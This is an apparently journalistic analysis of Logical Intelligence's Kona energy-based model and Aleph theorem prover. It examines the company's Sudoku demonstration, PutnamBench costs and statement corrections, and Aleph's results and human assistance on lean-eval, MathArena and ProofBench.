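Logical Intelligence's marketing makes much stronger claims. Its product page, *Kona 1.0*, carries the slogan "Certainty, Not Probability" and promises to replace "trust with proof". Those claims do not fit the technical description, in which the energy is learned and the gradients are approximate, so certainty would have to come from a checker such as Lean. Bodnia and Hanin ask only for a score that tracks progress "even if imperfectly".

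### The Sudoku demonstration

Logical Intelligence introduced Kona 1.0 in January 2026 with a public demonstration in which Kona solved hard Sudoku puzzles alongside well-known LLMs. Bodnia said in the announcement that Kona showed "the first credible signs of AGI" (artificial general intelligence). LeCun said true reasoning should be an optimisation problem, solved by minimising an energy function.

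Logical Intelligence published results after about a week, in *What Sudoku Reveals About AI Reasoning Architectures* (2026). Kona solved 96.2% of the puzzles and took 313 milliseconds on average. The LLMs (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2) together solved 2% and took up to 90 seconds. GPT-5.2 did best among them, solving 6.9%. By the time of publication, Kona had solved nearly 13,000 puzzles for about $4 of computing, while the LLM calls had cost around $11,000.

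The company prevented all the LLMs from writing and running code, because an LLM could otherwise have written a short program that tries digits and backtracks whenever it reaches a contradiction. As the company argues, that would have tested coding ability rather than the ability to work through the puzzle. But the restriction also ruled out the cheapest way for an LLM to solve Sudoku, so the cost comparison is a poor guide to what a customer would pay.

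Kona and the LLMs also differed in preparation. Kona learned Sudoku for the demonstration, but the company did not fine-tune the LLMs on it. The company argues that fine-tuning would have tested memorised patterns, and says Kona learned the constraints without training on solved puzzles. In a separate experiment, it trained Kona with half of each solution hidden. The company's claim that the comparison is purely between architectures is still too strong, because only Kona was trained specifically for Sudoku.

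Later research makes Kona's Sudoku result look less impressive. In *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000x Faster than Looped Models*, Whittington (2026) trained an updated version of an energy function from the 1980s. After 42 milliseconds of training on one graphics processor, it solved 99.996% of the test puzzles in Sudoku-Extreme. Whittington considers energies an "extremely promising direction" for learning to reason, but warns against using puzzles this easy to judge whether a method will scale up. Kona was tested on different puzzles, so the percentages are not directly comparable. But Whittington's result shows that a model can be excellent at Sudoku without being capable of much else.

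An explicit energy function isn't necessary for Sudoku either. Chen and colleagues compared their energy-based model with looped models, which repeatedly update an internal state without an energy to guide them. The best looped model reached similar accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme but needed up to 345 times as much computation. That difference is a good reason to study energy-based models further.

Logical Intelligence argued from its demonstration that an architecture that can't handle Sudoku won't be able to supervise industrial control systems or billions of dollars in transactions. Aleph is a problem for this argument, because GPT-5.2, which failed 93% of the Sudoku puzzles, is also the model the company credits with helping Aleph solve nearly all of PutnamBench. Proofs are full of constraints too, but GPT-5.2 could use Lean to check its work on them. Testing a model without its tools can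 badly underestimate an agent built around it.

It is also unclear how well skill at Sudoku would carry over to Lean. TWiT.tv's *Why Energy-Based AI Models Could Change How Businesses Use Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an AI-generated summary of an interview with Hillmann, describes energy-based models as trained on a dataset for a particular task, such as robotics or materials science. If that applies to Kona, Kona would need training on proofs before it could help with them. That requirement would also undercut Bodnia's January statement, which listed improving "without being retrained for each task" among the marks of general intelligence.

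### Which models Aleph has used

Logical Intelligence has described Aleph many times since November 2025, but it has rarely named the models behind it.

| Date | Publication | Models behind Aleph | Kona |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2025 | Report on the first 500 PutnamBench solutions | None named | Not mentioned |
| Early December 2025 | Press release on that result | "built on top of an LLM" | Not named; a "core model" due in 2026 |
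| 22 December 2025 | Report on 637 solutions | "more expensive models", none named | Not mentioned |
| 6 January 2026 | Report on 668 solutions | None named | Not mentioned |
| Undated, after 6 January | Post about the 668 solutions | GPT-5.2; "currently standard LLMs" | Integration listed under "What's next" |
| 21 January 2026 | Post on energy-based models | "Kona, LLMs, and other tools" | One of the tools Aleph coordinates |
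| 14 May 2026 | First post on the May benchmarks | None named | "in alpha release" |
| 20 May 2026 | Second post on the May benchmarks | "models like ChatGPT", for research and training tasks | Not mentioned |
| 21 May 2026 | Press release on the May benchmarks | None named | "forthcoming" |
| 25 August 2026 | Report on all 672 solutions | None named | Not mentioned |

The undated post is the most informative because it names GPT-5.2. In it, Isenbaev and Hanin also say the company avoided tying Aleph to one model because it wanted to develop its own model separately from the agent. They mention combining Aleph with Kona only at the end, as a plan.

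GPT-5.2 cannot have produced all 668 solutions, though, unless the company had early access to it. OpenAI released the model on 11 December 2025, and Aleph's first 500 solutions were on the leaderboard by 30 November. GPT-5.2 could have helped with at most the last 168, and the company submitted 137 of those only four days after the release. The company has not named the earlier model it must have used for most of the solutions, but the December press release makes clear that Aleph was built on an LLM at the time.

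The best evidence that Aleph does use an energy-based model is the company's post of 21 January, which describes Aleph, in the present tense, as coordinating calls to Kona as well as LLMs. The company may already have connected Aleph to Kona by then, or it may have been describing the intended design. In the same post, it mentions the PutnamBench score without crediting Kona for it, and praises Kona mainly for spatial tasks.

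In May, the company was still describing energy-based reasoning models as a future development. In its 14 May post, it called Aleph "an intermediate layer toward something larger" and argued that verified code generation would ultimately need a different architecture, such as Kona's. It did not name any model used for lean-eval, VeriSoftBench or Verina in its three May announcements. Those scores probably came from LLMs as well, but the evidence is weaker than for PutnamBench.

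By August, Logical Intelligence was advertising a second model, Gesha, alongside Kona. Its website described both as "latent reasoning models", which plan in vectors rather than in text. One version of the site labelled Kona "for EBMs" and Gesha "For LLMs", while another called Kona "spatial" and Gesha "textual". The August report on PutnamBench mentions neither model, though Gesha seems the more natural fit for Aleph because Lean code is text.

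No published benchmark report credits Kona or Gesha with any of Aleph's proofs. Logical Intelligence seems unlikely to have used either without disclosing it, because the company sells energy-based reasoning and a top score that depended on its own model would be excellent publicity.

### How energy-based models got the credit

Much of the confusion started with Logical Intelligence's own publicity. The company announced the first 500 solutions in December 2025 under a headline about a shift "Beyond Large Language Models". In the release, it acknowledges that Aleph was built on an LLM, then calls the results "a strong signal that native EBM architectures offer a clear path to trustworthy AI". That conclusion does not follow, because the success of an agent built on an LLM is evidence for agents built on LLMs.

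The release also claims that Aleph beat "hybrid EBM systems that still depend on LLM scaffolding". Less than two months later, Bodnia and Hanin recommended a hybrid that uses energy-based models for reasoning and LLMs for coordination.

Lean users had noticed the difficulty before they saw the release. In the forum thread, Ayush Agrawal pointed to a company post about "non-autoregressive energy-based models", which do not generate an answer token by token. Jiang wondered why a completely new architecture would not be much bigger news. Gerben Koopman found the claim strange because language is sequential. Eric Wieser quoted the company's description of an earlier model, LI-1.0, whose pieces "move together, like magnets", and thought it sounded like diffusion.

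One participant, who had seen a "lot of red flags", trusted the company more after finding the release a day later. The result now seemed more incremental, but also more believable. The participant still thought the company was confident that its energy-based model was doing "the heavy lifting", and was disappointed that the release did not credit Lean, which was very likely providing the certainty the company advertised.

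The mistake reappeared with the May scores. On 16 May 2026, Blockchain.News' *Aleph EBMs Top Formal Reasoning Benchmarks* reported that "Aleph's energy based models" led the major benchmarks. It cited a post by LeCun that, by its account, announced that energy-based models were back and that Aleph was in the lead. Both statements could be true without an energy-based model having produced Aleph's lead. Logical Intelligence's press release five days later did little to clear this up. It introduced the company as a pioneer of energy-based reasoning models in the same sentence as Aleph's scores, and mentioned that Kona was still "forthcoming" only in the company description at the end.

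### How to test Kona's contribution

Aleph's successive PutnamBench results can't show whether Kona helps, since the company changed both the budget and the models between runs. A useful test would run the same version of Aleph, with the same LLM, on the same theorems with and without Kona. Both setups would need the same time and cost limits, with Kona's computing costs included. Because an LLM's answers vary between attempts, each setup should run several times.

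A third version could replace Kona with an LLM that rates each plan. Google's LEAP already uses an LLM this way, and its designers found that LEAP solved one hard Putnam problem with this reviewer but failed without it. If the LLM helped Aleph as much as Kona did, the benefit would come from reviewing plans early, not from the energy function specifically.

Aleph has solved every problem in PutnamBench, so its score there cannot rise. Kona could still make those proofs cheaper or faster to find, or help Aleph prove more theorems on a harder benchmark. The kernel would check every proof the same way, so the comparison would not depend on anyone's opinion of energy-based models.

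Logical Intelligence is well placed to run this test because, according to Bodnia, it first built Aleph to compare its own model with others. It has not published any such comparisons.

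## PutnamBench: from 500 problems to all 672

Aleph needed four runs, spread over nine months, to complete PutnamBench. In each run after the first, it attempted only the problems it had not yet solved, with a new spending limit. Logical Intelligence published times, costs and counts of Lean checks along the way, so readers can work out where the score came from and how it compares with rival provers' scores.

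### What PutnamBench asks

The benchmark covers Putnam competitions from 1962 onwards. George Tsoukalas and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin released it in July 2024 with 640 Lean statements, and volunteers helped add more. The total reached 660 in 2025, then 672 after that December's competition added twelve. According to the *PutnamBench* paper, 253 of the original statements involve algebra and 226 involve analysis, the theory behind calculus. Only 26 involve combinatorics and nine involve probability.

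About 60% of Putnam problems require an answer as well as a proof. In problem B5 from 2008, the solver must find all continuously differentiable functions *f* such that, for every rational number *q*, *f*(*q*) is rational and has the same denominator as *q*. The answer is all functions of the form *f*(*x*) = *x* + *n* or *f*(*x*) = −*x* + *n*, where *n* is an integer. For example, adding 2 to 3/4 gives 11/4, which still has denominator 4.

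A problem that says "find all functions" must be restated as a theorem before Lean can check a proof of it. PutnamBench puts the answer in a separate definition called `solution`, and the theorem is that a function has the required property exactly when it belongs to `solution`. A prover can either find the answer and prove it correct, or start from the official answer and supply only the proof.

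The harder version has a loophole. A prover could define `solution` as "all functions with the required property", which would make the theorem trivially true. In the forum thread where Tsoukalas announced *PutnamBench*, Adam Topaz gave an example using the Riemann hypothesis, which was unproved at the time. Asked whether the hypothesis is true, a prover could answer with the hypothesis itself and then prove that it is equivalent to itself. Tsoukalas replied that the team had no general rule for what counts as a finished answer, and had run its own tests with the official answers filled in.

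Logical Intelligence doesn't say in its run reports which version Aleph attempted. If Aleph was given the official answers, it started with information that students at the Putnam have to find themselves on roughly 400 of the 672 problems. According to the *PutnamBench* website, finding the answer can be the hardest part.

Language models may also have been trained on English solutions, since books of Putnam solutions go back decades. A model that reproduces one still has to translate it into Lean, but it can skip much of the work of finding a proof. Tsoukalas and colleagues searched for existing formal proofs of their problems and found none, and they keep new formal proofs out of the benchmark.

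The 2025 problems are a cleaner test because they were new that December, so memory of old solutions can't explain the results. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* reports that the company's prover solved eight of the twelve by the end of the competition and the other four in the following days. ByteDance's prover solved eleven within nine hours, according to *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025), by Jiangjie Chen, Wenxiang Chen and colleagues. Aleph had only four problems left in the whole benchmark by early January, so it had solved at least eight of the 2025 problems.

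### Four runs

| Published | Limit per problem | Problems attempted | Newly solved | Total | Average time | Average Lean checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2025 | $100 | 660 | 500 | 500 of 660 (75.8%) | 2 h 48 min | 1,841 |
| 22 December 2025 | $300 | 172 | 137 | 637 of 672 (94.8%) | 13 h 34 min | 4,241 |
| 6 January 2026 | $1,000 | 35 | 31 | 668 of 672 (99.4%) | 25 h 56 min | 6,569 |
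| 25 August 2026 | $500 | 4 | 4 | 672 of 672 (100%) | about 17 h | at most about 260 |

The averages cover only newly solved problems. Those in the last row come from subtracting the earlier runs' figures from the totals that Logical Intelligence gave in August.

The PutnamBench score of 668 that Logical Intelligence announced on 20 May dated from 6 January. The company wrote that Aleph had reached the top of several benchmarks "this week", but Aleph had led the PutnamBench leaderboard since 30 November.

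The January report also describes the 668 solutions as the result of "a single attempt per problem", which is true only within each run. Aleph had usually already failed twice on the problems it solved in January, once at the $100 limit and once at $300. Logical Intelligence explains this elsewhere in the report, and its leaderboard entry noted the three runs.

Solutions cost from nine cents to $1,468.74 and took from two and a half minutes to more than 69 hours. Aleph averaged just over six hours per problem, even with many Lean checks running in parallel, while students at the Putnam get six hours for twelve problems. The most checks Aleph ran on any problem was 37,061, in the first run, where no solution cost more than about $103. Each of those checks must therefore have cost less than a third of a cent, and most of the money presumably went on the language models.

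### What the solutions cost

Logical Intelligence reported that the first 500 solutions cost $11,669, or about $23 each. The next 137 averaged $167, the 31 after that averaged $349, and the last four averaged $1,084, bringing the total for all 672 to $49,714. On these figures, the first 500 solutions covered almost three-quarters of the benchmark for less than a quarter of the total cost.

In these figures, the company counts the money spent on a problem only once Aleph has solved it. If Aleph spends $100 on a problem in the first run and $300 in the second, then solves it for $50 in the third, the third run's costs include the full $450 and the first two runs' costs include none of it.

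The reports contain enough detail to reassign the costs to the run in which Aleph incurred them, assuming every failed attempt used its full limit. The company makes the same assumption when it explains its costs.

| Run | Reported cost of new solutions | Per new solution | Estimated spending in that run, failures included | Per new solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 limit | $11,669 | $23 | $27,700 | $55 |
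| $300 limit | $22,875 | $167 | $22,400 | $163 |
| $1,000 limit | $10,833 | $349 | $7,200 | $233 |
| Final run | $4,336 | $1,084 | $140 | $35 |
| All runs | $49,714 | $74 | $57,400 | $85 |

In the first run, Aleph failed on 160 problems at about $100 each, which adds $16,000 to the cost of the successes. Including the failures raises the average cost per solved problem from $23 to $55. The higher figure is a better guide to what a solution cost at that stage, because a customer would pay for failures too. The estimated total is higher than the reported one mainly because Logical Intelligence leaves out its earlier attempts on problems whose statements turned out to be wrong.

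The last row changes most. Aleph had apparently failed on three of the final four problems at all three earlier limits, spending $1,400 on each. The statement of the fourth seems to have needed correcting, so its earlier attempts don't count. That leaves only about $140 of the $4,336 for the August run. The estimate is rough, but the last four problems clearly look expensive because of the earlier failures.

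Larger budgets probably weren't the main reason for the later gains. Excluding the first run's spending, successful proofs in the $300 run cost less than $90 on average, which is below the $100 limit at which Aleph had failed on most of the same problems. Aleph was also making a fresh attempt, some of the statements had been corrected, and Logical Intelligence had changed the setup to favour more expensive models.

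The August proofs suggest an even bigger change in the models. They averaged about 5,300 lines, nearly three times as long as January's, but took at most about 260 Lean checks each instead of 6,569. Unless the company changed how it counts checks, Aleph was getting far more right before running a check in Lean. The most likely explanation is a stronger language model, though the August report doesn't name one.

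### Correcting the questions

Lean users found errors in PutnamBench on the day Tsoukalas announced it. David Renshaw suspected that the statement of the 2008 problem about denominators, an example in the paper, did not have its intended meaning. It gave the required property as a default value, which Lean does not enforce in a theorem. The theorem therefore stated that, for any property, the functions with that property are exactly *x* + *n* and −*x* + *n*, which is false for a property that every function has.

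Another problem, A5 from 2013, concerns the areas of triangles in three-dimensional space. Eric Wieser noticed that the Lean statement made every area zero, because it measured volume and a flat triangle has none. In March 2025, Joseph Myers pointed out that the version then in the benchmark was still wrong, because it used a notion of distance that doesn't give ordinary areas. Myers thought it was hard to be confident in a formal statement without also writing a formal proof.

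Aleph had to write proofs for the whole benchmark, so it was well placed to find such mistakes. After people at the company had checked its proposals, the maintainers accepted 28 corrections: 15 from the second run, 12 from the third and one more by August. The company had excluded all problems with changed statements from its first score.

Logical Intelligence has published two different totals for the corrections as of January. The run report gives 27 for the score of 668, but a company blog post about the same score mentions only 15 statements that Aleph refuted and corrected. The post probably repeats the December figure, which was also 15, though Aleph may have found counterexamples to 15 statements and other kinds of mismatch in the remaining 12.

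When an entrant proposes changes to the test, even a small change can make a theorem much easier. The main protection against this is the maintainers' approval. Corrections made this way still usually raise scores, because provers tend to expose false statements rather than ones that are too easy.

Leaving false statements in the benchmark would be worse, however, because no prover could then reach 100%. The same problem has distorted scores in physics. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Sous, 2026) reports that experts reviewed six benchmarks and found that most of the supposed model errors they audited came from faulty questions, reference answers or grading. After they repaired or removed the flawed questions in one benchmark, GPT-5.6-Sol's average score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%.

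Wieser argued in the PutnamBench thread that maintainers should correct mistakes as people find them, even though this can invalidate old results. Updating Lean or Mathlib can also change how hard a problem is, but freezing everything would reward provers for working well with outdated software.

The corrections affect Aleph's percentage more than its ranking. If all 27 corrected problems counted as failures, Aleph's January score would fall from 668 to 641, or 95.4%, still well ahead of the best rival on the leaderboard, which had 581. But 12 of the 31 problems Aleph added in January had corrected statements, so a good part of its last step towards 100% came from corrections to the benchmark.

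### Seed-Prover 1.5 and Hilbert

In May, Logical Intelligence compared Aleph's 99.4% with 86% for ByteDance's Seed-Prover 1.5 and 69% for Apple's Hilbert. ByteDance and Apple had reported slightly higher scores, 87.9% and 70.0%, because they divided by the 660 problems that existed when they ran their tests. The lower figures are consistent with dividing by 672. For Hilbert, that would count twelve problems as failures even though they came from a competition held more than two months after its result. ByteDance solved eleven of those twelve in a separate run, and adding them to its original 580 would bring Seed-Prover 1.5 back to about 88%.

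Hilbert was tested before Aleph's corrections to errors in the benchmark, and Seed-Prover 1.5 probably was too. Some of their failures may have been on statements that were impossible to prove.

The differences in computing budget are larger and harder to adjust for. A prover usually solves more problems if it can run for longer. The first version of ByteDance's system, described in *Seed-Prover* (2025) by Luoxin Chen, Jinming Gu and colleagues, solved 201 problems with a light search and reached 331 when it could use a heavier search on the rest. Each doubling of Seed-Prover 1.5's computing budget added roughly the same number of solved problems. It found most of its solutions within a few hours, but some took more than two days.

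| System | Reported budget per problem | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Seed-Prover | 18 days on an H20, an Nvidia chip | 50.4% |
| AlphaProof (Google DeepMind) | 500 days on a TPU, Google's AI chip | 56.1% |
| Hilbert | "pass@1840" on average | 70.0% |
| Aleph, first run | $100 limit | 75.8% |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | 10 days on an H20 | 87.9% |
| Aleph, first three runs | Up to $1,400 in total | 99.4% |

These budgets are hard to convert into one another. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, ten days on an H20 would cost $480, much more than Aleph's average but less than the cost of its hardest problems. Aleph's language-model fees also include the provider's profit as well as the cost of the chips.

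Hilbert's "pass@1840" is also hard to interpret. Jason Rute explained why in a forum thread started by Xue (2026), *Anthropic in IMO/Putnam/PutnamBench/Erdos ?*. Originally, pass@*n* meant that a model wrote *n* independent proofs and at least one worked. With agents, some researchers count every call to a model, while others count each run of the agent as one attempt, even if it makes thousands of calls. For example, Rute said that Hilbert and Aleph work in similar ways on similarly large budgets, but have vastly different pass@*n* numbers on the leaderboard.

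If Rute is right about the budgets, Aleph's first run is the fairest comparison with Hilbert. Aleph solved 500 of 660 problems and Hilbert solved 462, a clear lead but much smaller than 99.4% against 69%. Aleph also had the advantage of coming two months later, when general-purpose models were improving quickly. Varambally and colleagues had shown how much Hilbert's score depended on such a model.

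Aleph solved 80 fewer problems than Seed-Prover 1.5 in that same first run. It pulled ahead in its second run, helped by new models and corrected problem statements. Aleph had the best score in May, but the size of its lead is weak evidence of how much better its design is.

### Was the record under 2% "last summer"?

Logical Intelligence made this claim about "state-of-the-art AI provers" in all three of its May 2026 announcements, so "last summer" meant the summer of 2025. The record had passed 2% before that summer began.

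| Date | Best reported result | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | GPT-4 and COPRA, an agent built on it | 1 of 640 | 0.2% |
| March 2025 | Self-play Theorem Prover | 8 of 657 | 1.2% |
| April 2025 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 49 | about 7% |
| By July 2025 | Goedel-Prover-V2 | 86 of 657 | 13% |
| July 2025 | Seed-Prover | 331 of 657 | 50.4% |
| September 2025 | Hilbert | 462 of 660 | 70.0% |
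| November 2025 | Aleph | 500 of 660 | 75.8% |
| December 2025 | Seed-Prover 1.5 | 580 of 660 | 87.9% |
| December 2025 | Aleph | 637 of 672 | 94.8% |

The claim would have been true in March 2025, when the leading prover had solved eight problems with up to 4,096 attempts at each. But *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025) reported 49 solutions in April, and ByteDance had solved half the benchmark by the end of July. Logical Intelligence may have been thinking of the summer of 2024, or of general-purpose models given one attempt at each problem and no feedback from Lean, but neither reading fits what it wrote. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best in Tsoukalas's March 2025 tests of such models, solving three problems.

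The mistake makes nearly all the progress look like Aleph's. Other teams took the record from 1.2% to 70% between March and September 2025, before Aleph appeared on the leaderboard. Aleph then raised it by 38 problems in its first run. After ByteDance's result, Aleph raised it by another 57 in its second run, 31 in its third and four in its last.

Much of the rapid progress in 2025 came from methods the benchmark's maintainers had expected to work. When Tsoukalas tested general-purpose models that March, their proofs often looked right but failed because of Lean syntax errors. Tsoukalas predicted that an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could take first place if it could revise its proofs over several rounds. The next day, a forum member called GasStationManager, later one of the leaders of Axiom Math's prover, tried a small version of this. Claude had failed the easy 1988 problem in Tsoukalas's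 test, but solved it when it could use Lean.

### The leaderboard after a perfect score

On 25 August 2026, Aleph was in first place on the PutnamBench leaderboard, with all 672 problems solved. According to the PutnamBench website, the leaderboard will include results that come with a research paper describing the general method. Aleph's entry is supported by run reports and blog posts instead, so the maintainers have either relaxed this rule or decided that those were enough.

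The maintainers can check Aleph's proofs without knowing how it found them. But outsiders could not repeat the experiment, because Aleph was still not publicly available in August. They have to rely on the company's figures for the costs and the number of attempts.

A benchmark that provers can finish may still be useful. In the thread that Xue started, Myers suggested giving an AI the same problems many times, without letting it learn from earlier attempts, and measuring how its use of time and other resources varies. Researchers could also compare the different proofs it finds. Aleph's reports contain only one successful proof per problem, so they can't show whether a problem that cost $300 to solve would usually cost that much or whether that attempt was unusually expensive. A rival could also still clearly beat Aleph by solving all 672 problems for much less than the roughly $57,000 that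 Aleph seems to have needed.

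## Harder mathematics: lean-eval, MathArena and ProofBench

In the company's May announcements, Aleph scored lower on two other tests than on PutnamBench, solving about half the theorems on lean-eval and a third of those on MathArena. By October, Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, had run Aleph on ProofBench, a set of 100 theorems that it also gave to 52 language models. These tests offer some evidence of how much an agent like Aleph adds to the language models it calls, a question PutnamBench left open.

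### What lean-eval asks

Putnam problems usually have short solutions once someone has the right idea. Most lean-eval problems are named theorems from university courses and research papers, and their proofs often rest on theory that Mathlib lacks. The Lean developers, who run the benchmark, ask for theorems that are hard but usually not open, preferably with a published proof in ordinary mathematical language. A prover therefore mostly has to translate a known argument into Lean and build whatever Mathlib is missing, and seldom has to discover the argument itself.

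On 1 June 2026, lean-eval's *Problems* page listed 112 theorems, including Fermat's Last Theorem and the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved in the early 2000s. Others are much less famous, such as one Julia Himmel contributed, based on a puzzle from the website Project Euler. The puzzle is to find the smallest *N* such that any collection of whole numbers from 1 to *k* that adds up to *N* can be split into two groups with equal sums. For *k* = 3, the answer is 12. Six is too small because 2 + 2 + 2 can't be split into two groups that each add up to three. The entrant has to prove that, in general, the answer is twice the least common multiple of the numbers from 1 to *k*.

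Anyone can submit a solution. According to *Lean Eval*, lean-eval's guide for contributors, entrants should leave the file containing the theorem unchanged and write their proof in a separate one. A program called comparator counts the proof only if both Lean's own kernel and NanoDa, an independently written checker, accept it. The Lean Kernel Arena tests such checkers on both valid and invalid proofs. Entrants get no extra credit for readable or reusable code.

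Some lean-eval problems leave definitions blank as well as proofs. One requires the entrant to define the Jacobian of a curve, a geometric object, and then prove a list of its properties. PutnamBench had a loophole in its blank answers because it had no general rule for what counted as an answer. On lean-eval, the required properties restrict the definition, so the problem's writers must list enough of them to rule out wrong definitions.

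According to leanprover's *lean-eval-leaderboard* (2026), solved problems stay on an entrant's record permanently, even if a later submission fails. A score is therefore a running total, with no common deadline, budget or limit on attempts. Entrants choose the model name shown beside their results. They can also add a note on how they produced each proof, but comparator doesn't check these notes.

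One of the benchmark's makers acknowledged that Aristotle, Harmonic's prover, has a handicap, because the maker typically dropped a proposed problem as too easy if Aristotle could solve it with a single query. This can distort the ranking a lot. If two equally good provers each solved 50 of 100 candidate problems on their first attempt, with 35 in common, dropping the first prover's 50 would leave 50 problems, of which the second had already solved 15 and the first none. More attempts would help the first prover catch up, but the ranking would still make it look weaker than it is.

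### From first place to outside the top two

| Date (2026) | Aleph | Other leading entrants | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 May | 31 | Aristotle 27 | 60 |
| 20 May | 27 | Seed Prover 26, Aristotle 24 | 55 |
| 1 June | 43 | Seed Prover 45, Aristotle 38 | 112 |
| November | Not in the top two | Axiom Prover 264, Humanfia 262 | Probably 304 |

The first two rows come from Logical Intelligence's posts. The company did not explain why Aleph's total fell by four, but the most likely reason is that the first figure included test problems, which don't count towards the ranking. These are trivial theorems, such as 2 + 2 = 4, that let entrants check their setup. Aleph cannot have lost the four problems by failing them later, because solved problems stay on the record.

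Removing five test problems would reduce the total from 60 to 55. If Aleph had solved four of them and Aristotle three, their scores would fall to 27 and 24, the figures Logical Intelligence gave on 20 May. By 1 June the leaderboard had seven test problems, and Aleph had solved five. Aleph's headline score of 31 therefore probably included a few trivial test theorems.

ByteDance made its first submission on 20 May, and by 1 June its Seed Prover had overtaken Aleph on the Lean developers' leaderboard. Seed Prover had solved every theorem that Aleph had, plus the Liouville–Arnold theorem from mechanics and Rokhlin's lemma, which is about the long-run behaviour of repeated processes. Another round of submissions could have reversed this small lead. Aristotle was only five problems behind Aleph despite its handicap.

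The number of problems had roughly doubled in the meantime, so Aleph's share fell from 49% to 38% even though it had solved 16 more. The June list included the disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture. Aleph had formalized the disproof in late May but had assumed two older theorems without proving them. Comparator doesn't allow such assumptions, and the disproof was not among Aleph's 43 solutions.

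By November, Axiom Math led the Lean developers' leaderboard with 264 theorems, having made its first submission only on 29 August. Its prover had earlier solved all twelve of the 2025 Putnam problems. A team called Humanfia had 262. The leaderboard's header showed 304, probably the number of problems, since the same position had shown 112 in June.

Aleph was third at best by then, with no more than 262. Its last exact score is the 43 from June. The first place that Logical Intelligence announced in May had lasted less than three weeks. The lower ranking doesn't show that Aleph had stopped improving, because an entrant that stops submitting falls behind as others continue.

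### How much help Aleph had

Each of Aleph's 43 solutions on the June leaderboard has a note about how the company produced it. According to these notes, Aleph solved 35 of the theorems with no human intervention and the other eight with some human help.

| Theorem | What people did |
|---|---|
| Brouwer's fixed-point theorem | Told Aleph which proof to follow after a first attempt failed |
| Schauder's and Kakutani's fixed-point theorems | Pasted in Aleph's proof of Brouwer's theorem |
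| Existence of Nash equilibria | Pasted in Aleph's proof of Schauder's theorem |
| One half of Schur–Weyl duality | Pasted in Aleph's proof of the other half |
| Lidskii–Last theorem | Gave Aleph its own earlier proof of a related inequality |
| The Project Euler puzzle | Replaced a shortcut that lean-eval doesn't accept |
| Ramsey's theorem for finite graphs | Changed one line to suit a newer version of Lean |

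Brouwer's theorem is the only case in which people supplied a mathematical idea. In two dimensions, it states that every continuous map from a disc to itself sends at least one point to itself. The same is true for a ball in any number of dimensions.

The lean-eval problem page outlines a standard proof. Suppose that every point *x* moves to a different point *f*(*x*). A line drawn from *f*(*x*) through *x* eventually reaches the edge of the disc. Sending each *x* to that point would continuously squash the whole disc onto its edge while leaving every point of the edge in place, which is impossible without tearing the disc. Textbooks often prove that last step with algebraic topology, which can detect that the edge goes around a hole while the disc has none.

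Aleph's first attempt relied on a theorem of this kind, about spheres in every dimension. That theorem was another of lean-eval's problems, and Aleph could not prove it. The people running Aleph judged that Mathlib had too little algebraic topology for this approach, so they told Aleph to follow a proof by John Milnor instead and listed the topological tools it should avoid. Milnor's argument replaces the topology with calculus, mainly by studying how a volume changes. Mathlib covers calculus much better, and Aleph's second attempt succeeded.

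The hint was substantial help, because choosing an argument that the library can support is one of the main skills in formalizing mathematics. Aleph's proofs of Schauder's and Kakutani's theorems used Brouwer's, and its proof about Nash equilibria used Schauder's, so four of the 43 solutions depended on the hint. Aleph might have found another way to prove some of them, but the company did not report trying.

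Aristotle proved these four theorems in a different order. It began with the existence of Nash equilibria, which it proved without human supervision, according to its note. Most of its proof of Brouwer's theorem came from an intermediate result in that work, and its proofs of Schauder's and Kakutani's theorems reused the Brouwer proof. A prover could therefore solve this group of problems without being told to use Milnor's argument, although a person did prompt Aristotle for the last three theorems.

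Pasting in earlier proofs is closer to clerical work. Logical Intelligence kept all the problems in a single Lean project, so Aleph could use a theorem it had already proved. Each submission had to work on its own, so someone copied the earlier proof into it, which a short program could probably do. The change to Ramsey's theorem was also minor. It was needed because lean-eval had moved to Lean 4.30 and Aleph supported versions only up to 4.29.

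Without the eight assisted solutions, Aleph's score would be 35. But excluding them would be unfair unless the same rule applied to its rivals, whose notes are less detailed. ByteDance attached the sentence "Automatically proved by Seed Prover" to 18 of its 45 solutions, including the four related theorems, and left the other 27 without a note. It did not mention whether Seed Prover had reused earlier proofs. A strict reading of the notes would penalise Logical Intelligence for being unusually open about its interventions.

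### The native_decide shortcut

The human change to the Project Euler proof concerned a Lean command called `native_decide`. Aleph had used it twice to settle small numerical claims. One of them was

∑ *i*(*i* − 2) ≤ 3 × 2 × 1 / 2, where *i* runs from 1 to 3.

In Lean's natural numbers, 1 − 2 is 0, so the three terms on the left are 0, 0 and 3. The right-hand side is also 3, so the claim is true, and a computer can check it just by working out both sides.

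Lean can prove a claim by calculation in two ways. With `decide`, the kernel carries out the calculation, following the rules of logic at every step. With `native_decide`, Lean compiles the calculation to machine code, runs it and accepts the answer. This is much faster for large calculations, but the proof then depends on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. The compiler is a far larger program, and a bug in it could let a false claim pass.

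A proof that uses `native_decide` depends on an extra axiom, which marks its reliance on Lean's compiler. Comparator permits only three standard axioms on lean-eval, so it would have rejected Aleph's original proof. The team replaced both uses with `decide` without changing the mathematical argument. This worked because the numbers were tiny. To save time, the team made this edit instead of rerunning Aleph in a strict mode that avoids `native_decide`.

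Vals AI made the opposite choice for ProofBench and accepts `native_decide`. It rejected such proofs at first, then decided this was unfair because its instructions to the models banned only new axioms, and the axioms `native_decide` relies on already come with Lean. Benchmarks can therefore differ slightly in which Lean proofs they accept, although this change affected only seven models, by one problem each.

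Large calculations are still possible without the shortcut. Humanfia later proved a theorem about the tricorn, a relative of the Mandelbrot set, using 470 megabytes of source files, mostly numerical data for Lean to check. The team compressed the files to 27 megabytes for its submission, and the kernel still checked every piece.

### MathArena and ProofBench

MathArena's 41 theorems come from recent research papers on arXiv, so they are closer to current mathematics than student competition problems are. According to Logical Intelligence, Aleph had proved 14 of them by 20 May, while GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and Aristotle had each proved seven. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 had each proved six.

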